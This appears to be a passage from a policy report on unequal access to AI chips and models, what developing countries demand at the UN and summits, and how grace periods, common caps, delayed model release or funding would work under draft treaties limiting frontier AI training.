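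The controls on China may also harm other countries indirectly. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. This leaves latecomer countries with one fewer alternative to Nvidia. Huawei would probably have more chips to export if China could buy more American chips or make more of its own.

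### Being refused access and losing it

Unequal AI rules can leave a country unable to get chips or models, or let it get them on terms that allow another government to take them away. Critics of these rules often treat the two harms as one, though the second can be worse.

Suppose a hospital has ten technicians who each screen ten patients a day, 100 in total. With AI, each can screen 14, the 40% improvement that the World Bank reported for clinics in Bangladesh. Seven technicians can now screen 98 patients, so the hospital lets three go. If the supplier then withdraws the AI, the seven can screen only 70 patients a day, compared with 100 at a hospital that never had the AI.

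The first hospital saved three salaries while the AI worked, and after enough years those savings could outweigh the loss. The hospital could also have kept the three technicians and screened 140 patients. The harm from losing access depends on how much a user has given up to rely on the AI and how quickly a replacement is available.

China has faced both refusals to sell and the withdrawal of access. In 2022 the United States barred sales of the best chips to China, which gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. Many of these companies also rented chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule now threatens that supply. Most poor countries have lost little so far from refusals to sell. But any country whose hospitals or ministries rent a foreign model could lose access to it, including rich allies of the United States.

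A licence or a higher cap would help a country that cannot buy chips, but a country that rents access to AI needs other protections, such as a required notice period, a second supplier, or an open-weight model it can run itself. The January 2025 rule gave companies 120 days to comply, while the June 2026 order took away access at once. A government that thinks a model is immediately dangerous will not want to give months of notice, but it could keep an older model available, as happened in June. The hospital would then keep its service, with some loss of accuracy.

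Leading states also have a reason to prefer access they can withdraw. If someone discovers that a model helps people make weapons, its developer can shut down an online service but cannot recall published weights. Leading states may therefore refuse a latecomer that demands a permanent right to the newest models. The latecomer may do better to accept revocable access to the newest models for work that can stop for a few weeks, and to run its hospitals on an older model that nobody can switch off.

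## Official statements, votes and surveys: what developing countries ask for

In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) attributes these counts to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, who said that AI governance "must prevent a new divide". Few governments would disagree, so it is hard to tell from such speeches what a country would accept or pay for. Votes are more useful because each government has to take a position on a particular text.

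### Votes on export limits

Since 2021 the UN General Assembly has adopted all four resolutions that China proposed on peaceful uses of technology. The third, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), echoes the Non-Proliferation Treaty by recognising an "inalienable right" of all states to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It objects to "undue and increasing restrictions on exports", especially to developing countries, and calls for non-discriminatory agreements negotiated by all states.

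The resolution concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and never mentions AI. But when the Assembly adopted the fourth resolution in December 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun linked it to AI and the widening technology gap between North and South, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He also condemned the abuse of export controls.

The first vote below took place in the full UN General Assembly (2021), and the other three in a committee where every member state also has a vote.

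| | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| Whole resolution, November 2024 | 102 | 53 | 25 |
| Complaint about export limits, November 2024 | 87 | 53 | 22 |
| Call for further talks and possible guiding principles, November 2024 | 94 | 53 | 17 |

Support for the whole text grew by 24 votes, while the number of opponents, mostly the United States and its allies, stayed the same. China's new supporters were therefore probably countries that had abstained or not voted in 2021. The complaint about export limits had less support than the whole text, and Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all abstained on that complaint.

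India voted against the complaint and abstained on the whole resolution, although it had once led criticism of the nuclear treaty's double standard. A likely reason is that it has since joined three of the four main groups that coordinate export controls. Argentina and Türkiye, which belong to all four, also voted against the complaint. But South Africa belongs to three and voted for the complaint, so membership is only part of the explanation.

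A vote like this is good evidence of a grievance or a bargaining position, but not of harm. Malaysia voted for the complaint, and the American cap of January 2025 would probably have limited its chip imports. Chad also voted for the complaint, though it was nowhere near being able to buy enough chips to reach the cap. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both needed American licences for advanced chips at the time, but Saudi Arabia voted for the complaint and the Emirates abstained.

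The resolution also asks for less than its language suggests. It urges governments not to keep restrictions that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", so the United States can argue that its chip controls break no treaty and don't have to change.

### Votes on who makes the rules

Countries agree more easily on resolutions that don't assign blame. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. China proposed it, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. The resolution encouraged richer countries to help poorer ones with skills, infrastructure and research, but did not commit any country to a specific amount of funding.

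A Russian draft on AI governance was much more divisive. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, it also emphasised that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies; the European Union objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had started.

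Developing countries were also divided. Cuba argued for a meaningful role in setting AI rules, Mexico voted in favour with reservations, and Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next UN dialogue on AI. More than fifty of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, did not support the draft.

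Zambia's objection is a practical one, that a government may have an equal right to speak at a meeting in Geneva but lack the money to send an expert. The Group of 77 (2026) had asked for travel support in April 2026 for the same reason.

### The meetings in New Delhi and Geneva

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits, the first in the Global South. Ninety-two countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed its declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts fifteen references to AI safety in the 2023 summit's declaration, fourteen in 2024, six in 2025 and none in the New Delhi declaration, which referred to "secure and trusted" AI.

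Leaving out the word "safety" in New Delhi may have helped India get the signatures of the United States and Britain. Both had refused to sign the 2025 statement in Paris and had since dropped the word from the names of their own AI institutes. The omission therefore does not show that developing countries rejected safety as a concern of the rich. A working group at the summit still proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools for the Global South.

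India also launched a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, but only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, far fewer than signed the general declaration.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs emphasised that developing countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it.

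South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) came closer to saying that the divide is becoming entrenched. It warned that developing countries could become permanently dependent on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own data, and argued that a handful of large economies cannot decide the rules alone.

The Group of 77, the developing countries' own bloc, supports a different explanation for the gap than export controls. It called the lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills a fundamental challenge, above all in the least developed countries. If that is the main obstacle, lifting export controls would do little for those countries. The bloc has diplomatic reasons to choose words that all its members can support, so its silence about a particular government would prove nothing. But its diagnosis matches the measurements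 of electricity, internet access and skills.

### What China and the United States offer

Ten days after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and gives totals of ten African and twelve Asian members. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). That brought the total to 36, just under a fifth of the UN's membership.

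China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, when its premier, Li Qiang, warned of an AI "monopoly". The organisation offers training, joint research and the sharing of open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. China has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places. That would be about 37 for each member of the Group of 77 if they were divided equally, enough to strengthen a ministry or a university department but not to create a national industry.

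China has its own reasons to want the Global South's support. It is the main target of American chip controls, and each vote against export limits helps it present its complaint as one shared by most of the world. Its companies also want customers, and an organisation based in Shanghai would increase its influence over AI rules. These motives don't make the training places less useful. But China's draft export controls of October 2026 would make it harder for other countries to install some Chinese models than to rent them, which is hard to reconcile with its warnings about monopoly.

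The American offer is more commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages that combine American chips, models and applications, and to help foreign buyers finance them. The order's stated aim was to spread American technology and standards and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's rivals. A buyer could get a working system sooner than by waiting for a UN fund, but would depend on American suppliers, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users.

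Other governments have their own interests too. Russia is under an American arms embargo and could expect to be refused if it applied for advanced chips, so a UN resolution against technological monopoly directly serves its interests. India gains standing with both the great powers and the developing world by presenting itself as a bridge between them.

Competition between the offers may help latecomers more than either offer alone, because a government that can buy from China has a better chance of getting good terms from the United States. Brazil and Indonesia joined the Chinese organisation while keeping their ties with American companies. But countries with money or a useful location have more to bargain with than poor ones.

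### Sorting the demands

The African Union's continental AI strategy, which its members endorsed in July 2024, calls for investment in infrastructure, skills and local data, and for national AI laws and institutions. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to have the central role in AI governance. They also wanted developing countries to have better access to technology and more say over the rules.

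A joint BRICS statement can hide a lot of disagreement among the members. Those who belonged at the time split over the 2024 complaint about export limits. China, Russia, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia voted in favour, India voted against, and Brazil, Iran and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Sorted by content, the demands look like this:

| Demand | Who has made it, and how |
|---|---|
| Access to models | BRICS leaders, through open-source development and easier technology transfer |
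| Compute | The New Delhi charter, through wider access to basic AI resources |
| Training | The Group of 77, and the sponsors of the 2024 capacity-building resolution |
| Money | African governments, through a $60 billion fund; Zambia, for taking part in talks |
| A say in the rules | South Centre, Cuba and BRICS leaders |
| Freedom from restrictions | Supporters of the peaceful-uses resolutions, for exports |
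| A grace period | Nobody |

The sums involved are small compared with the AI industry. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. At 2025 prices, the fund could buy about 96,000 H100 chips if it spent nothing on training, buildings or electricity. India alone is aiming for 100,000 AI chips of various kinds by the end of 2026.

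The closest thing to a request for a grace period came from Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia. According to Chen, he argued at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governance should not begin with regulation and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. He did not propose a length for the delay, an obligation to postpone regulation or a rule that would apply afterwards. He spoke as a former leader, so his remark does not commit Mongolia.

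The least developed members of the WTO have repeatedly sought and won more time to comply with its patent agreement, so developing countries are not opposed to grace periods in general. But that agreement imposes duties on them, and no worldwide AI treaty does so yet. Under an export control, the seller in California has to get the licence, so giving Kenya ten more years to comply would achieve nothing. Governments may start asking for delays if a treaty limits what they can train or requires them to inspect their data centres.

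### Builders, users and regulators

The Global South has no single position on AI, partly because its members want different things from the technology. India and the Gulf states are trying to build their own AI industries. Companies announced over $200 billion of investment around the New Delhi summit, and the Indian government's target of 100,000 chips is about three times the number in its national programme in May 2025. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and they bargain directly with Washington. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates got looser chip limits after giving support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

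Even in India, people disagree about how much to build. An essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues rejects a "sovereignty moonshot", an attempt to make everything at home. It recommends that India become hard to replace at a few points in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position in negotiations. This would protect India from being cut off by giving it something to withhold in return. Smaller countries would find this strategy hard to copy.

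For the least developed countries, a large national model is a distant aim. The Group of 77's emphasis on connectivity and basic skills fits their situation better, as does cheap access to models that others have built. Their interests could conflict with those of developing countries that are building their own large models. A treaty that banned large training runs but guaranteed low-cost access might suit Malawi, but it would stop India from training the models it is spending public money to develop.

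Some African governments want more regulation. Kenya and Nigeria are both drafting laws with demanding duties for AI providers, and the Nigerian bill would require yearly impact assessments for high-risk systems. These bills are hard to reconcile with the idea that developing countries simply want to be left alone until they catch up. However, a government can want to impose duties on foreign AI companies and still resent limits that foreign governments impose on its country.

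Civil society groups disagree with many of their own governments about who is responsible. A joint statement by two Global South networks, which CIPESA (2026) published before the Geneva dialogue, accuses a few American and Chinese corporations of consolidating neocolonial economic structures and says they control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. On this view, replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one would change little. The groups propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. CADE describes this as a public computing facility with a central hub and a network of research centres, open to innovators and researchers from developing countries.

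Such a facility would address the complaint about dependence better than a subscription to a company's model would, if no single government could close it. The physics laboratory is an imperfect precedent, because its member states pay for it together and its research has few direct commercial or military uses. A public AI centre would need a rule about which models it could train, and the countries paying for it would probably want to write that rule.

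### Why the South could matter for dangerous AI

Many researchers assume that only the United States, China and Europe can affect the risk of a global AI catastrophe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have considerable influence, for these reasons:

1. A country may build supercomputers that can train very capable models. India had already deployed 18 supercomputers under a national programme, though not all were powerful enough for this.
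2. It may host the data centres in which foreign companies train their models.
3. Developers there may modify powerful open-weight models in dangerous ways.
4. Its workers may do the rating of model outputs that companies use to train models to behave as intended.
5. In treaty negotiations, developing countries have often changed both the rules and the way that other people think about the problem.

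Malaysia's data-centre boom has since supported the second reason, and American officials now write rules about who may rent chips there. The third is hard to measure, but it has become more important as open models have improved. The fourth depends on whether companies keep hiring large numbers of human raters in these countries.

The fifth is the most relevant to the dispute over haves and have-nots. The paper cites two arguments that developing countries made in earlier negotiations: that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and that public health mattered more than patents. It then considers the possibility that they will come to see very capable AI as essential to their development. Safety limits would then be much harder to negotiate, because each one would look like another attempt to keep poor countries poor. Leading states therefore have a practical reason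 to take the complaint seriously, even if they think it is mistaken.

Abungu and colleagues assume that such AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and focus on who could help prevent it. These countries also have their own reasons to care, because their people would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, which the paper defines as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The poorest countries might suffer most, as defenders of limits argue.

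### What people in developing countries think

In early 2025 the American Pew Research Center surveyed roughly 30,000 adults in 25 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI and 16% were more excited than concerned. Most of the rest were equally concerned and excited. But many respondents had little information about AI. About half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

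Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI well. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. These medians combine rich and poor countries, so opinion in Africa or southern Asia alone could be quite different. Still, China's low figure suggests that signatures from governments do not guarantee public trust.

A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published in 2025, covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The online survey missed people without internet access, who are the majority in the poorest countries. Respondents in emerging economies were probably richer, more urban and more familiar with AI than most people there, so the real difference in attitudes may be smaller.

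About 70% of respondents across all 47 countries thought AI needed regulation. They mainly had in mind rules to protect them as users, such as laws against AI-generated misinformation, and the survey did not cover chip exports or extra time for poor countries. A government that sought to delay safety rules in its own market might therefore find that many of its citizens wanted them sooner.

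## Draft AI agreements: when would a grace period close the gap?

Researchers, not governments, have written the most detailed plans for limiting advanced AI worldwide. Some would cap the size of training runs, others would control who may buy chips, and others would share the benefits of AI without limiting it. A grace period would have a different effect under each type of plan.

### What the plans would do

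The strictest draft treaty is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a monitored site, and they could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. A new international agency would develop safeguards for the largest training runs, and countries that did not apply them could not import the most advanced chips. A country that later complied would regain access. Belfield accepts that critics may object to an unfair divide, as they do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates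 could resent the rule. He replies that American export controls already divide countries, and that in 2024 they gave China no comparable way to regain access.

*India's AI Gambit*, a mid-2025 essay by Waslekar, calls for an "inverse" Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would cap training runs at 10²⁸ FLOP, a level so high that it would affect only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese. The essay also proposes a limit of 10²¹ FLOP for running models, but doesn't specify a time period. If the limit is per second, it would allow about a million H100s, but if it is a total, a single H100 would reach it in twelve days.

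*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares ways for leading states and companies to share chips, models or profits with poorer countries, but does not propose a treaty.

| | Superintelligence ban | Secure Chips Agreement | "Inverse" treaty | Benefit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All members, ideally every country | Chip producers, and countries that want their chips | All countries, but in practice a few companies | Nobody, unless a treaty includes it |
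| Limit | 10²⁴ FLOP for each training run, with approval needed above 10²² | Safeguards for the largest runs | 10²⁸ FLOP for each training run | None |
| Non-members | No AI chips or machines to make them | No state-of-the-art chips | Not specified | Depends on the donors' terms |
| Who decides | A council that starts with the United States and China | The agency and the participating states | Not specified | Donor states and companies |
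| What latecomers receive | Chips for approved uses, but no right to others' models | Chips, if they comply | A shared laboratory and three regional training centres | Chips, access to models, or money |
| How it ends | No end date; the council decides when it is safe | Access returns when a country complies | Ten years at first, with reviews every five | Donors can stop |

Other proposals are milder or more centralised. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which developers above a certain amount of compute would face strict oversight and audits but could still train their models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would let a single international organisation develop the most advanced AI while everyone else observed a moratorium. Many countries would join the moratorium, but few would take part in the research. All signatories would share the benefits, though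 the mechanism for sharing them would still have to be designed.

### What the leading states would keep

Under the superintelligence ban, companies could keep models they had already trained above the limit, and even train them further, using up to 10²³ FLOP. Other members would get access to these models only if the owner agreed. The date the treaty took effect would therefore matter much as 1 January 1967 does in the nuclear treaty. While the ban lasted, a company that missed the date by a week could not train a model equal to one finished just before it.

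The comparison is incomplete because many of these models are open-weight. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, yet it can run on sixteen H100s, the most the treaty would leave unmonitored. A ministry in Malawi could therefore run a model that nobody there could legally train. It could also adapt the model to local languages with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, which would take sixteen H100s about ten weeks, although anything above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

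The best closed models would stay with their owners. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit, and leading companies have trained larger models since. Scher and colleagues would leave old models in use partly because nobody can recall published weights. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models could do little to speed up work on superintelligence. Leading models have become much more capable since then, so a treaty signed now would either leave their owners with a bigger advantage or have to restrict how those owners use them.

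Chip factories could matter even more than models, and a latecomer would have little chance of building a chip industry under the treaty. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, which is better than what many latecomers get under American export controls. But selling a member the machines that make AI chips would require the whole council's consent, because a country might build factories, leave the treaty and then have its own supply for years. The treaty would also restrict research into faster AI chips, and the council could limit how many AI chips the world produces.

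Latecomers would also have less formal power than they have under the nuclear treaty. The council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members, who could only make recommendations. Inspecting a suspicious site would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese experts, would put the United Nations at the centre instead. That would give latecomers a much larger say but slow decisions down, which Scher and colleagues tried to avoid by keeping their council small.

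Waslekar's cap largely avoids the problem of old models. No known model had reached 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, so the leading companies would have had no models above the cap to keep.

### How long it takes to reach the limit

A simple calculation shows when an exemption from a training limit would be useful. Suppose a latecomer's largest training run uses *C* FLOP, and each year its developers can manage a run *a* times as large as the year before. After *t* years, the largest run is *C* × *a*ᵗ. It reaches the limit *T* after

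*t* = ln(*T*/*C*) / ln(*a*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rates below are illustrations, not forecasts. The first two columns of results are for a country that starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-2, its model of 2019. The last is for Waslekar's cap. It starts at 10²³ because the essay puts the cap at 100,000 times what India's models use.

| Yearly growth in the largest run | From 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | The same, if algorithms also improve threefold a year | From 10²³ to 10²⁸ FLOP |
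|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 142 years | 6.0 years | 236 years |
| Doubling | 10.0 years | 3.9 years | 16.6 years |
| Quadrupling | 5.0 years | 2.8 years | 8.3 years |

An exemption doesn't help a country until its training runs reach the limit, because smaller runs are allowed anyway. If the runs double in size each year and take ten years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, a ten-year exemption expires just as it becomes useful. If they quadruple each year instead, they reach the limit in five years, and the exemption is useful for the remaining five.

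A ten-year exemption therefore helps a fast-growing latecomer such as India or Saudi Arabia much more than a poor, slow-growing country. A longer exemption for slower countries would correct this, but its length would also depend on a guess about their growth.

Under Waslekar's plan, if India's largest training run quadrupled each year, it would reach the cap of 10²⁸ FLOP with 1.7 years of the first ten-year term left. If it doubled each year, it would still be more than six years away when the term ended. The leading companies' runs would reach the cap much sooner, around late 2027, if they quadrupled each year from GPT-4's level in 2023. They would then have to stop growing. Even if India's largest run also quadrupled each year, the ratio between it and theirs would stay the same until then and shrink only afterwards.

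Waslekar expects a lack of capital, energy, hardware and talent to hold India back more than the cap would. The cost of reaching the cap supports this. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a hundred-day training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1.2 million H100s, costing some $36 billion at 2025 prices. India aims to have 100,000 AI chips of various kinds by the end of 2026.

Latecomers fare much worse if nothing limits the leading states. If the size of the leaders' largest training runs quadruples each year and that of the latecomers' doubles, the ratio between them doubles every year and grows 1,024-fold in ten years. A grace period would not prevent this unless the postponed duties were the main thing slowing the latecomers down.

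An export control can reduce *a* to nearly 1. At 5% growth a year, a country would need 142 years to get from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is longer than any realistic grace period.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that growth is smooth. Sixteen H100s need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so 160 of them, costing about $5 million, could finish one in roughly ten weeks. A country that could import the chips and hire experienced engineers might therefore reach the limit within a year or two, while one that could do neither might still be below it after ten.

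### What better algorithms change

If the number of calculations needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²¹ FLOP next year will achieve what a run of 3×10²¹ FLOP does now. The formula then uses 3*a* instead of *a*.

On this basis, a latecomer whose runs double in size each year would match the capability of today's 10²⁴ run in 3.9 years, not ten. Even if its runs did not grow, it would get there in 6.3 years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the highest rate, a latecomer whose runs double each year would need about 1.4 years.

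These figures are for catching up with a fixed level of capability, not with the leading states, because developers there can use better algorithms too. If everyone has the same methods, the ratio between a large training run and a small one doesn't change. If leading companies keep their methods secret, the gap in capability grows faster than the gap in computing power.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise people could eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers. The restriction would also take away latecomers' cheapest way to catch up. Their developers could keep using approved methods but could not legally invent a much better one to make up for having few chips.

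If algorithms improved anyway, the council could respond by lowering the limit. If it cut the limit threefold each year to hold capability constant, a latecomer whose training runs doubled in size annually would reach the limit after 3.9 years, at about 1.4×10²² FLOP. A ten-year exemption would then help the latecomer for six years, whereas it would not have helped at all under a fixed limit. But a model trained with 1.4×10²² FLOP at that point would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began, and the exemption would let the country exceed that capability.

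### The safety objection to exemptions

An exemption from a training limit helps a country only if it trains models that the treaty forbids to everyone else. If a latecomer's largest training run started at 10²¹ FLOP and quadrupled every year, it would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP after ten years, a thousand times the proposed limit and roughly fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the limit is set correctly, such a run could be as dangerous as one of the same size anywhere else.

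A reader commenting on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an earlier draft with one limit for all countries, objects to exempting even an international consortium. The reader argues that nobody knows how to build such AI safely, so it doesn't matter who builds it. The same argument counts against special permission for the leading states. A government that supports an exempt project run by its own allies cannot consistently use the argument against Kenya.

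Barnett explains that a mistake would be hard to correct because a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other governments that no copies remained. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Exemptions could also leave many chips in places inspectors do not visit. Barnett warns that countries expecting a future ban might stockpile chips, and a grace period with a known end date would give them another reason to. Some developing countries similarly expanded their production of ozone-depleting chemicals before their limits began.

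A treaty could reduce this second danger by exempting latecomers from the limit but not from monitoring. Inspectors would still know where the chips were and how large each run was. The treaty could also set a higher ceiling for latecomers instead of removing the limit. For example, a ceiling of 2×10²⁵ FLOP would let them match GPT-4. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP, a country would need 7.1 years to reach this ceiling if the size of its runs quadrupled each year, and 14.3 years if it doubled.

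This seems fair, since the leading states would be using models at least that large. But a ceiling in FLOP would become less safe as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for 7.1 years, a model trained with 2×10²⁵ FLOP at the end of that period would be as capable as one trained with about 2,500 times as much compute at the start. The ceiling would therefore have to fall over time, or the treaty would have to require tests of what the models could do.

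Giving latecomers access to old models would be safer than letting them train new ones of the same size. People have already used the old models, so they know more about those models' weaknesses. More users would still mean more chances for misuse, but nobody would have to start a training run with an unknown result.

### Delay, a common cap, later release and funding

The table applies four designs to the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The assumptions are the same as before: the latecomer starts at 10²¹ FLOP, algorithms do not improve, and the leading states keep GPT-4 but train nothing above the limit.

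| Design | Latecomer whose runs double yearly, after ten years | Latecomer whose runs quadruple yearly, after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year exemption | Trains at 10²⁴ FLOP | Trains at 10²⁷ FLOP |
| One cap for all | Trains at 10²⁴ FLOP | Trains at 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One cap, and old models released after five years | Also uses a model of 2×10²⁵ FLOP | Also uses a model of 2×10²⁵ FLOP |
| One cap, and funded chips and engineers | Could train at 10²⁴ FLOP years earlier | Could train at 10²⁴ FLOP years earlier |

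The exemption does no more for the slower country than the common cap does. It lets the faster country catch up with the leading states and then overtake them, which those states would be unlikely to accept.

A common cap lets latecomers catch up in new training runs because the leaders have to wait for them. But the leaders keep their advantage in old models and in chips. A country with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than a country with a thousand, even if neither may train a larger model.

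Releasing models after a fixed lag would deal with the first of these advantages. If the leading states stopped training larger models, latecomers would catch up once the lag had passed. If the leaders' training compute kept quadrupling each year, latecomers would be using models trained with 1/16 of the leaders' compute under a two-year lag, and 1/1,024 under a five-year lag. This ratio would stay constant, whereas the ratio between the two groups' own training compute would keep growing if leaders quadrupled theirs each year and latecomers doubled theirs.

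The lag also has to be shorter than the one latecomers would face without a treaty. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a promise to release models after five years would be worth little if the same treaty stopped companies from publishing weights.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without a release date. The Chamberlen family, barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Doctors elsewhere did without the instrument until a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they distinguish this claim from a right to decide how the technology is governed. The claim supports releasing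 useful models, but it doesn't give every country a right to train its own. Unlike the secrecy around forceps, a delay in releasing AI may also protect people from a dangerous use.

Funding would help most where chips and skills are the obstacles. Buying 160 H100s for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77 would cost about $670 million, less than a quarter of the $3 billion fund that the UN Secretary-General has called for. Electricity, buildings and engineers would add to the cost. Under the superintelligence ban, the two inspecting powers would also have to approve each large training run. Even so, funding could let many countries reach the training limit much sooner than waiting ten years would.

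*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that could provide access to advanced AI for countries that companies serve badly. It cites vaccine programmes that negotiate bulk contracts with pharmaceutical companies for low-income countries. A similar body could buy access to several AI models, which would make each country less dependent on one supplier.

Dennis and colleagues list five problems with such schemes. Markets may already spread the benefits. Donors may have little reason to pay, or may limit what they give because they compete with other states. Wider access may spread dangerous abilities, and a powerful state may use the offer to force policies on a weaker one. They therefore recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development, which carry little risk.

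A donor that gives cash or open-weight models has less power to coerce than one that provides online accounts. But Dennis and colleagues also see benefit sharing as a way to get countries to follow safety rules, which works only if the donor can withhold something. A treaty could reduce this conflict by guaranteeing basic access to every member and letting an international body, not a single donor, suspend any further access after a proven violation.

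Several drafts link restrictions to shared benefits without saying how much countries would get. *International treaty for global compute caps* has each member promise to work "in good-faith" towards measures for distributing the benefits worldwide, which is as open-ended as the nuclear treaty's promise of disarmament talks. ICT4Peace (2026) is more specific about what developing countries need, and would treat computing power as infrastructure and pay for them to take part in global negotiations. An enforceable promise would need an amount, a date and a consequence for missing either. The ozone treaty came closer, since a developing country could report that inadequate help had prevented it from complying.

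### When should the limits end?

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have had years of success in making AI systems behave as intended, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models. They also want a globally monitored project to carry out any further development. Meeting these conditions could take decades, and the council, rather than the other members, would decide when they had been met.

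In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for better ways to decide, but none of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed has a test for when its purpose has been achieved. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke compares possible tests by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties provide a precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is more relevant, though governments may disagree about how much is enough. A period without serious accidents would be weak evidence, because the limits themselves would have prevented the most dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately.

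Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. This would prevent the limit from becoming permanent by default and give governments time to learn how the limit affects safety research.

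But five years may be too short for latecomers. A country that started at 10²¹ FLOP and quadrupled its training compute each year would reach the 10²⁴ limit just as the first term ended. One that doubled its compute each year would still be at about 3×10²² FLOP. If the limit then disappeared, the countries with the most chips could immediately train much larger models, and the gap would reopen.

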